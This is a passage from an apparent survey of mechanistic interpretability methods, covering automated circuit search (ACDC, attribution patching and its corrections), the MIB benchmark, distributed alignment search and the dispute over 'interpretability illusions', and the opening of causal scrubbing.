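Trying to eliminate every departure would be a mistake, since an intervention is itself a departure from what the network would have done. Wang and colleagues could separate the name signal from the position signal only by making the two disagree with each other or with the rest of the sentence. Grant and colleagues accept much of this, noting that some tests create unnatural states on purpose and that a researcher may want to change a supposedly irrelevant direction to check that it is.

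Whether a departure from natural activations is harmful therefore depends on the claim. The patch through u₃ is good evidence that the added vector can make the network answer A, but poor evidence about how the network normally reaches that answer. For claims about normal operation, the researcher also needs to know whether later components respond as they do on natural inputs. Zhang and Nanda checked this for the name movers' attention. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and repeating it in different contexts, though nobody can test every context. They have no general method for telling which departures would undermine a given claim.

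## From patching one component at a time to automated circuit search

Each exact patch needs its own run of the model. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 connections, or edges, between the parts of GPT-2 small. Testing every edge on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs, and larger models have more edges and run more slowly. Wang and colleagues kept their search for the indirect object circuit manageable by choosing at each step which connections to test next. From 2023 on, researchers automated this search and then replaced most of the patches with estimates that need only a few runs.

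### Pruning from the output backwards

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher supplies clean prompts, matching corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with H, the graph of the whole model, at the output.
2. Take one edge that leads into the current component and give it the activation it has on the corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier stay corrupted too.
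3. Measure D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact model's predictions and those of the pruned graph. Remove the edge permanently if D(H without the edge) − D(H) < τ.
4. After testing all edges into this component, move to the next one towards the input.

A larger τ gives a smaller circuit. The order of the tests can change which circuit ACDC finds, because each test depends on what the algorithm has already removed. In the earlier two-unit network whose output is the maximum of A and B, corrupting A alone leaves the output at 1, so ACDC removes the edge from A. Corrupting B as well changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps the edge from B. The resulting circuit contains only one of two equally important inputs, and testing them in the opposite order would have kept the other. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer with this structure and confirmed that ACDC finds only one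 input.

The main test of ACDC was whether it could rediscover circuits that people had found by hand. On the task of completing a range of years with a later year, it selected 68 edges in GPT-2 small, all of them among the 262 in a reconstruction of the earlier circuit. These covered all five types of component but only about a quarter of the circuit's edges. On the indirect object task, one run selected nine heads, all from the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, but missed the negative name movers. A much lower threshold added these, along with many heads outside that circuit.

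ACDC's results depended heavily on the metric it used. Conmy and colleagues summarised recovery across thresholds as the area under a curve that plots correctly selected edges against wrongly selected ones. An area of 1 is perfect, and guessing would give 0.5. On the indirect object task, ACDC's area was 0.869 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and 0.589 with the logit difference. On the task with years, it was 0.853 with the divergence and 0.461 with the difference in probability between right and wrong years.

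When ACDC's circuit differs from one found by hand, the error can also lie in the hand-found circuit. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, earlier researchers had identified a circuit of eight heads with 464 edges among them. ACDC found a circuit with 98 edges that matched the model's predictions more closely and had a higher logit difference.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

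ACDC still runs the model once for every edge it tests. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the patches together. Let M(a) be the metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of one activation *a* while the input and everything else stay fixed. A patch changes the activation by δ, the difference between its values on the two prompts. For a small change, a curve is close to its tangent:

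M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + δ · ∇M(a)

estimated effect of the patch = δ · ∇M(a)

The gradient ∇M(a) contains the slope of the metric along each coordinate of the activation. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds this gradient for every activation in a single backward pass. The method therefore needs one forward pass on each prompt to obtain δ, and one backward pass through the run that the patch would alter. Each estimate then takes only a multiplication and a sum.

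GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each of them at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as four forward passes. Nanda therefore estimates that it uses 30,000 times less compute. He presents the method as a way to find candidates, which a researcher should then test with real patches. Missing an important component is therefore worse than flagging an unimportant one, because the researcher will catch a false positive during testing but will never test a component that the estimate ranked too low.

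Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges. Each component takes in a sum of earlier outputs, so corrupting the edge from component *u* to component *v* changes the input of *v* by exactly the change in the output of *u*. The score of the edge is:

score(u → v) = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · gradient of the metric at the input of v

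The edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit. This method, called edge attribution patching, recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But on the Python task, its estimates of the edges' effects had an R² of only 0.27 with the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large. A search can still work despite such errors if the important edges rank near the top. Syed and colleagues got better results on this task by running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

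### A saturating example

The estimate fails when the metric curves between the two activations. Suppose the metric is M(a) = 1 − e^(−a), which rises quickly at first and levels off near 1. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching it changes the metric by 0.95 in either direction.

| Method | Estimated size of the change |
|---|---|
| Exact patch | 0.95 |
| Gradient at the clean value, 3 | 0.15 |
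| Gradient at the corrupted value, 0 | 3.00 |
| Average of the gradients at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 | 0.69 |

The curve is nearly flat at the clean value, which makes the component look unimportant, but steep at the corrupted value, where the estimate is more than three times too large. Nanda found that the approximation works fairly well for small parts of a model, such as the output of one head, but badly for the whole residual stream, where a patch makes a much larger change.

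The last row of the table uses integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues had adapted to score neurons. With more steps, the average gradient gives a score closer to the exact answer. Hanna and colleagues combined this method with edge attribution patching. They blend the word embeddings of the two prompts in five proportions, run the model on each blend, and multiply the change in the output of *u* by the average gradient at the input of *v*. Five backward passes are enough to score every edge. However, blending the embeddings changes all the activations at once, not just the one on the edge, so the score would not equal that of an exact patch even with a very large number of steps.

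The averaging also solves a problem with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On the clean prompt, the divergence between the model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero for every edge, and plain attribution patching gives every edge a score of zero. Averaging avoids this by including the blended prompts, which have useful gradients.

Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits found with averaged gradients were at least as faithful as those found with plain edge attribution patching. Circuits found with exact patches were sometimes more faithful than both. Hanna and colleagues also objected to grading a search by its overlap with a hand-found circuit, because the circuits from both gradient methods overlapped heavily with the hand-found ones even where their faithfulness differed. A circuit can contain almost all the right components and still fail if it lacks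 one connection that the signal has to pass through.

### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error of each estimate with the next term of the same expansion:

exact effect = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation, so δᵀHδ measures how much the metric curves in the direction of the patch. H is far too large to write out for a real activation, but the formula requires only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass gives directly.

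Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). Corrections based only on the neuron's own curvature made the estimates worse.

The second-order term can also make an estimate worse if the patch is large. In the saturating example, starting from 0, the first-order estimate is 3 and the correction is −4.5, so the corrected estimate is −1.5, which has the wrong sign. Zhang and Wang therefore split the patch into smaller steps and correct each one. With five steps, the estimate in the example becomes 0.88, close to the true 0.95.

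They compared the methods on attention heads and other components in models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
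| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

Pythia-410M shows the same overshoot as the example. The correction barely helps on factual recall, the kind of task that causal tracing made famous, so a gradient is still a poor substitute for a patch there. Zhang and Wang corrupted the factual recall prompts by replacing one token with a random one, which may produce unusually large changes.

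The correction's advantage over integrated gradients is also small. With equal compute on the smaller models, the two methods tied in seven of nine comparisons and the correction did better in the other two. Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible for the largest models because it would take about 25 days of processor time per task. But by their count, the five-step correction they ran on Llama-3.1-8B needs as many backward passes as ten steps of integrated gradients.

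The more useful result may be a reliability score that flags potentially inaccurate estimates. It divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. In the saturating example it is 4.5/3 = 1.5, so the correction is larger than the estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged components were that far off. In GPT-2 small, one head in layer 4 had the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect object task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

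### Learned features as the nodes of a circuit

Fast estimates also let researchers search among much smaller units. A head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a circuit made of heads can be hard to interpret even when it is faithful. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, the learned directions that Chen and colleagues later used to study facts. They estimated effects with integrated gradients, but blended activations instead of input embeddings. This takes longer because the computation grows with the number of layers.

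People can edit circuits of readable features by hand. In a procedure called SHIFT, a person inspects the features a classifier relies on and ablates those that should not matter, such as signs of gender in a classifier meant to predict professions. The classifier then generalised better. Marks and colleagues also automatically produced thousands of feature circuits for behaviours that another algorithm had found.

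A team at Anthropic extended this work in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), using attribution graphs that each describe the model's computation on a single prompt. The team trained a replacement for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the residual stream, represents it with a small number of active features and uses them to approximate the MLP layers' outputs. For a given prompt, the replacement model uses the attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model's run. It also adds a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, so that its final output matches the original model's.

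With these quantities fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear and can be calculated exactly. The features and arrows describe the replacement model, and the original model may compute the same outputs differently. The graph also treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it cannot explain why a head attended where it did.

For this reason the team tested the graphs by intervening on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph indicated that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and inserted the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

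This is good evidence that the original model uses these features to reach its answer. But "Sacramento" is also the right answer to the Oakland prompt, so this swap would produce the same result if the features already represented the capital instead of the state. The evidence that they represent the state is observational, since it comes from the texts that activate them.

Readable features are not necessarily the best places to find a network's variables. In one test from their MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition, such as 17 + 25, in Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over layers, interchange interventions on selected sparse autoencoder features gave the predicted answer 38% of the time, compared with 47% for selected coordinates of the ordinary activation vector. Distributed alignment search, which learns the directions to intervene on, reached 54%.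 The benchmark used publicly available autoencoders, so better ones might score higher.

### Ranking the search methods

MIB also compares methods for finding circuits, using four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A fifth model was trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check directly whether a method ranks that circuit's edges highest.

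The first column of figures in the table gives the area under the curve for the known circuit (higher is better). The other columns give the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over many circuit sizes (lower is better).

| Method | Known circuit | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen | Colour questions, Qwen | Easy science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
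| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across tasks and models. Methods that select whole components did worse than those that select edges, because including a component adds all its outgoing edges to the circuit.

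Exact patching was best on GPT-2, but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor result. Exact patching also tests each edge with all the others intact, whereas a circuit has to work with most of the model corrupted. Edges that back each other up look unimportant when tested this way. An approximation can therefore lead to a better circuit than exact patching does.

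Information flow routes is the only observational method here. It includes an edge when one component's output closely resembles another's input, without intervening on either. Its circuits were usually better than random ones but much less faithful than those found using gradients. Faithfulness is measured by patching, so this comparison favours methods designed to predict the effects of patching. On the circuit whose correct edges were already known, information flow routes did as well as integrated gradients over inputs.

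### Different prompts, different circuits

A method with a good average score can still find very different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first used exact patches in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An edge may matter for some prompts and not others, so the variation in the exact effects is not measurement error. But it means that an average over a small set of prompts depends on which prompts are included.

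To see how much this changes the circuits, they drew 100 new datasets from the original one by sampling prompts with replacement, a procedure called the bootstrap, and repeated the search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

J = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

The average overlap was 0.561 across three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). Two 100-edge circuits with this overlap would share about 72 edges. Overlap rose to about 0.8 when the researchers reworded the prompts or generated new ones. Circuits in the Llama models were less stable than those in GPT-2.

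Changing the search settings had larger effects. For the task with years in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. Yet one of the six, a circuit of 10 edges, shared only 3 with the most typical circuit, which had 28, for an index of 0.086. A researcher could not have used faithfulness to choose between these circuits. The indirect object results in the same model are weaker evidence of instability, because those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and one different edge changes the index a lot. They were also poor circuits, disagreeing with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

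Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the overlap from at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. More prompts or better estimates might reduce the variation, so they do not claim to have shown that a model has no single circuit for a task. Their index counts every edge equally, so a few important edges could stay the same while the weaker ones change.

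## Patching learned subspaces, and the dispute over what it proves

Automated circuit searches choose among components that researchers define in advance, such as attention heads or autoencoder features. But the variable a researcher is looking for may lie along a direction that mixes many units, so swapping whole units cannot isolate it. In 2023 researchers began to find such directions by training the patch itself. These patches often succeed, but they can work through a pathway the network does not normally use. A flexible enough patch can even make a random network appear to follow a chosen algorithm.

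### A variable that matches no unit

Geiger and four co-authors give a small example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. A network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, must answer "yes" only if both are 1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive number means "yes"

The network is right on all four inputs. The obvious algorithm has one variable for each input, so a researcher might align the first variable with h₁. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable makes both variables 1, so the algorithm answers "yes". But swapping h₁ gives the hidden units the values 0.60 and 0.94, and the network outputs −0.26, or "no".

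The swap fails because h₁ also carries part of the second input. The weights are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is just the input rotated by 20°, and a researcher can rotate it back:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

Swapping y₁ and then undoing the rotation gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. The output is 0.08, and the network's answer is "yes", as predicted. The hidden layer already contained both variables before the swap, but neither matched a single unit.

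### Learning the rotation

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and how many rotated coordinates each variable may occupy.
2. The network runs on a base and a source input, and a rotation matrix R multiplies both activations.
3. The source's values replace the base's values in the chosen coordinates. The researcher undoes the rotation and lets the network finish its computation.
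4. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the output closer to the algorithm's answer after the matching swap. The network's own weights stay fixed.

After training on many pairs, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which network and algorithm agree. If the variable occupies a single direction v of length 1, the patch is:

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

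Geiger and his co-authors reached 100% accuracy on two tasks. In a network that compares two pairs of items, they found directions for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" that could not be split into representations of the separate items. They also found a perfect alignment for the lexical relation in MoNLI, where the 2020 search had matched only small subsets of examples. But this representation did split into two parts, one for each of the differing words. It held the identities of the two words rather than their relation, which later layers could work out from them.

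### How Alpaca checks a price

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say "yes" only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

DAS requires the researcher to guess how many coordinates a variable needs. Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns this number. It starts with soft boundaries, so a coordinate can be partly swapped, and sharpens them during training until each coordinate is swapped fully or not at all. They trained it in seven of the model's 32 layers and compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly.

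| Algorithm | Intermediate variables tested | Best accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower price? | at least 0.85 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower price? Is it below the upper one? | at least 0.85 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the two prices | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of prices | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

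Wu and colleagues could not have distinguished these algorithms using Alpaca's answers alone. The swaps favour the two that check boundaries, and they report that the alignment held when they changed the inputs and instructions. The evidence against the other two is weaker because, as they acknowledge, the search may miss an alignment that exists. The rotation matrix also has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so a trained patch may succeed partly by exploiting parts of the network that have nothing to do with the task. Random rotations don't measure how much it can gain this way, because they test only untrained patches.

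### A patch through a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The unit h₂ would affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only h₃ transmits the input to the output. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that combines h₁ and h₂. The two activations differ along v by 4/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)·v = (2, 2, 0) to the base activation (1, 0, 1).

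| Direction of the patch | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ combined | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The combined patch works as well as patching h₃. It takes how the inputs differ in h₁ and writes half of that difference into h₂, which changes the output. Someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that the network stores x along v. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

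Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space, the null space of the layer's output weights, have no effect on anything later. To test whether a patch relies on these dimensions, Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into a null part and the remainder, which they call the row part, and patch along the row part alone. If most of the effect disappears, the original patch was relying on the disconnected null part.

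### Name positions and facts in GPT-2

They applied this test to the indirect object task, in which the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers which position to avoid. Between these two groups lies the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for name position in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They scored each patch by how much of the logit difference it removed:

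decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / original logit difference)

Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
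| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so they defined the connected part there by what the name movers' queries can read.)

Patching along the learned MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, whereas patching the entire layer slightly increases it. The learned residual direction keeps nearly all its effect when its disconnected part is removed. It is also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

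Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. Stronger evidence comes from a control in which Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction in its activations, with an even larger effect. Such a direction can therefore exist in a layer with untrained weights.

They expect most MLP layers between two communicating components to contain one. The layer reads the residual stream, so its activations vary with whatever signal is passing through. Its output weights can write in almost any direction, including the one that later heads read. A patch only needs to combine an activation direction that varies with the signal and one that affects what those heads read.

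The same pattern appeared in factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For pairs of facts such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, patching along a learned direction in one MLP layer could change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect vanished when only the direction's row-space component was patched, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

These patches are closely related to ROME's edits. With W for the layer's output weights, the two interventions add the following to its output:

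patch along v: (v·h_source − v·h_base) Wv

rank-one edit W + abᵀ: (b·h) a

A ROME edit and a subspace patch along a direction v both add a fixed vector, scaled by a number that depends on the activation. Makelov and colleagues found the patch that best imitates each ROME edit, allowing v to have any length, and the two were very similar in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the null part of v, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed through a dormant route, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing found nothing. Makelov and colleagues treat this as a reason not to infer that the layer stored the fact, but not as a flaw in the edit, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

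### The reply

Several of the researchers behind DAS responded within two months. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such patches exist but reject the word "illusion". They regard the patches as discoveries about how a network distributes its representations.

Their main argument is that a good direction can fail the test. In the copying network, the output depends on the hidden units only through the combination (0, 2, 1). The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), therefore splits into a null part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a row part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the row part moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, even though h₃ carries the signal.

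That figure depends on leaving the row part at its reduced length of about 0.45. The formula for patching along a direction assumes a length of 1, and when the row part is rescaled to that length, the output does reach 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss entirely. Even with rescaling, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in so small a network, because the row part of the "illusory" direction also points along (0, 2, 1) and therefore passes too. GPT-2's MLP layers have a row space of up to 768 dimensions, where the result is not predetermined.

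The geometric point behind the example still holds. Inputs make activations vary in certain directions, and those directions need not avoid the null space of the next layer, so a faithful representation will usually have some component in that null space. Wu and colleagues add that a network can have several valid descriptions at once, just as x − x + x copies x in more than one way. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden layer of their example would make the illusory direction look like the natural one.

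Wu and colleagues' reply also disputes the experiments. GPT-2 solves the name task 91.6% of the time, but patching the MLP direction flips only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They also object that the logit score can show a large effect when the model's answer doesn't change. For example, a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference.

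This warning about the score is fair, but it doesn't describe these data well. The average logit difference was about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Removing 46.7% of the logit difference lowers that ratio to about 6.5. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect of this size matters for a single component, because several components usually share a signal and three like this one would change the model's answer.

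The reply by Wu and colleagues is more damaging on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a patch aligns the network with a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and many directions could do that. Wu and colleagues would instead train on many examples and test on others. This criticism does not apply to the name task, where the test sentences were new.

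They then used DAS to trace name position through GPT-2. At layer 8, alignment accuracy was about 11% in the layer's input, 48% in the output of its attention heads, 4% in the MLP's activations and 69% in the layer's output. No single head in the layer scored above zero, and the two that Wang and colleagues had singled out scored less than 20% together. They took this to mean that the signal comes from many heads acting jointly.

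Both sides get almost the same numbers and agree that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the name's position. They disagree about the MLP. One could say that the MLP contains two subspaces that carry the position and normally cancel, and that the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation that would exclude this account. They find it unlikely because near-exact cancellation would have to occur in layer after layer, and because random weights produce the same effect. Their case for an illusion also assumes that heads and MLP layers are meaningful units, and it weakens if researchers may freely mix activations across them.

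The random-weight control seems decisive enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the MLP plays a role in what GPT-2 does without intervention. As Grant and colleagues point out, a dormant direction by definition hardly varies on real inputs, so a patch that makes it vary has moved the network away from its natural activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the edit succeeds but does not identify the natural mechanism. They add that a feature can still be useful for controlling a model when the mechanistic account of it is wrong.

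### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS allows only rotations and similar linear maps. The theory of causal abstraction has no such restriction, and some evidence suggests that networks encode certain concepts non-linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

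- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Every layer's activation is different for every input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The three-digit addition task gives an idea of why. A map can turn each activation into two codes, each of which identifies the whole input. A swap then combines the first code from the source 5, 4, 8 with the second from the base 1, 2, 3. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can send it to any activation, including one that makes the network output 12 (5 + 4 + 3), as the algorithm requires. The same method works for every other pair of inputs. On ordinary inputs the two codes agree and the network behaves as usual, so the method works only if the network already solves the task.

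Such a map is a lookup table for the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting and note that the theorem does not show that the map can be learned from limited data. They therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones, and tested them on new examples.

In a small network trained to compare two pairs of items, linear maps aligned well in early layers but much worse in the third. Non-linear maps aligned almost perfectly in all three, so alignment no longer showed which layers held the variables. When random weights replaced the trained ones, the most complex map still exceeded 80% accuracy. For one algorithm, with a variable that copies the first item, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

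They also tested whether Pythia language models solve the indirect object task with an algorithm that records the order of the names and picks the answer accordingly. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models cannot do the task, so the map must have supplied the solution. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear maps came close to this only by the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

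Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not hold for linear maps, so researchers could restrict themselves to those. But this restriction assumes that networks encode variables linearly, and researchers who adopt it may miss variables encoded in another way. Without any restriction, they can confirm anything. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise. The older dispute about how powerful a probe should be also ended without agreement.

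The Pythia results suggest a practical control, training the same kind of map on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the map scores as well there, the alignment is not evidence of what the model has learned. Linear maps need this check too, since earlier studies sometimes found above-chance alignment in random models. Restricting the map to be linear also doesn't rule out dormant routes, which Makelov and colleagues found with a single direction.

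### Several explanations for one network

Even when the map is simple, a perfect alignment may also not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and co-authors, examined networks small enough to search for all candidate explanations. Some methods find a circuit and then interpret it, while others start with an algorithm and look for it in the activations. Neither approach led to a single answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit allowed several interpretations, several algorithms aligned with the same network, and one algorithm aligned with several subspaces.

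The three-digit addition task allows such a case. A network that keeps the digits in separate units until the end passes the test for an algorithm that first adds A and B, but it also passes for algorithms that first add B and C or A and C. For example, if a researcher runs the network on the base input 1, 2, 3 and replaces the values of the last two units with those from the source input 5, 4, 8, the network outputs 1 + 4 + 8 = 13, as the algorithm that first adds B and C predicts. All three algorithms score 100%, although the network computes none of these partial sums.

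These matches differ from those Sutter and colleagues obtained in random models because here the network does the addition and the alignment only groups its units. Swapping individual units would show that the units hold separate digits.

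## Testing a whole explanation, and what evidence a mechanistic claim now needs

A patch tests one claim about one part of a network, but an explanation of a behaviour usually contains many claims about which parts matter, what each represents and which parts make no difference. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a method for testing these claims together. The method replaces every activation that the explanation allows it to replace, all in the same run, and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

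### Swaps that should change nothing

The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph and matches its nodes to parts of the network. Suppose a network receives three numbers and must answer "yes" if either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results, while part C and the third number are irrelevant.

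If this is right, the researcher can replace A's activation with the one it has on any other input that gives the same result for the first number. The same goes for B and D. C's activation can come from any input at all. The algorithm makes these replacements recursively, from the output back to the input, and draws a new random input at each step. For the original input (5, 6, 7), one draw might be:

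| Part | What the new input must match | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | One of the first two numbers is above 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | The first number is above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (9, 1, 2) |
| B | The second number is not above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (2, 3, 8) |
| C | Nothing | (1, 7, 5) |

A receives only the 9 from (9, 1, 2). The hypothesis treats the other two numbers as irrelevant to A, so they come from another random input. Likewise, B receives only the 3 from (2, 3, 8). The network now computes its answer from pieces of several inputs, but it should still answer "yes". If A did depend on the third number, some random draws would produce wrong answers.

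An interchange intervention can also give a variable a new value, such as a partial sum of 9 instead of 3 in the three-digit addition task, which should change the network's answer. Causal scrubbing would only replace the 3 with a 3 from another input, so the answer should stay the same. If the hypothesis places the sum in a part that the network ignores, that swap won't reveal the mistake. Scrubbing catches it by also randomising everything outside the hypothesis, including the part that really carries the sum. An ordinary interchange intervention is a better test of what a variable does, but it is a weaker test of whether the explanation has left something out, because it leaves the rest of the network intact.

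### Recovered loss

The team scored explanations by the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the right answers a high probability:

recovered loss = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

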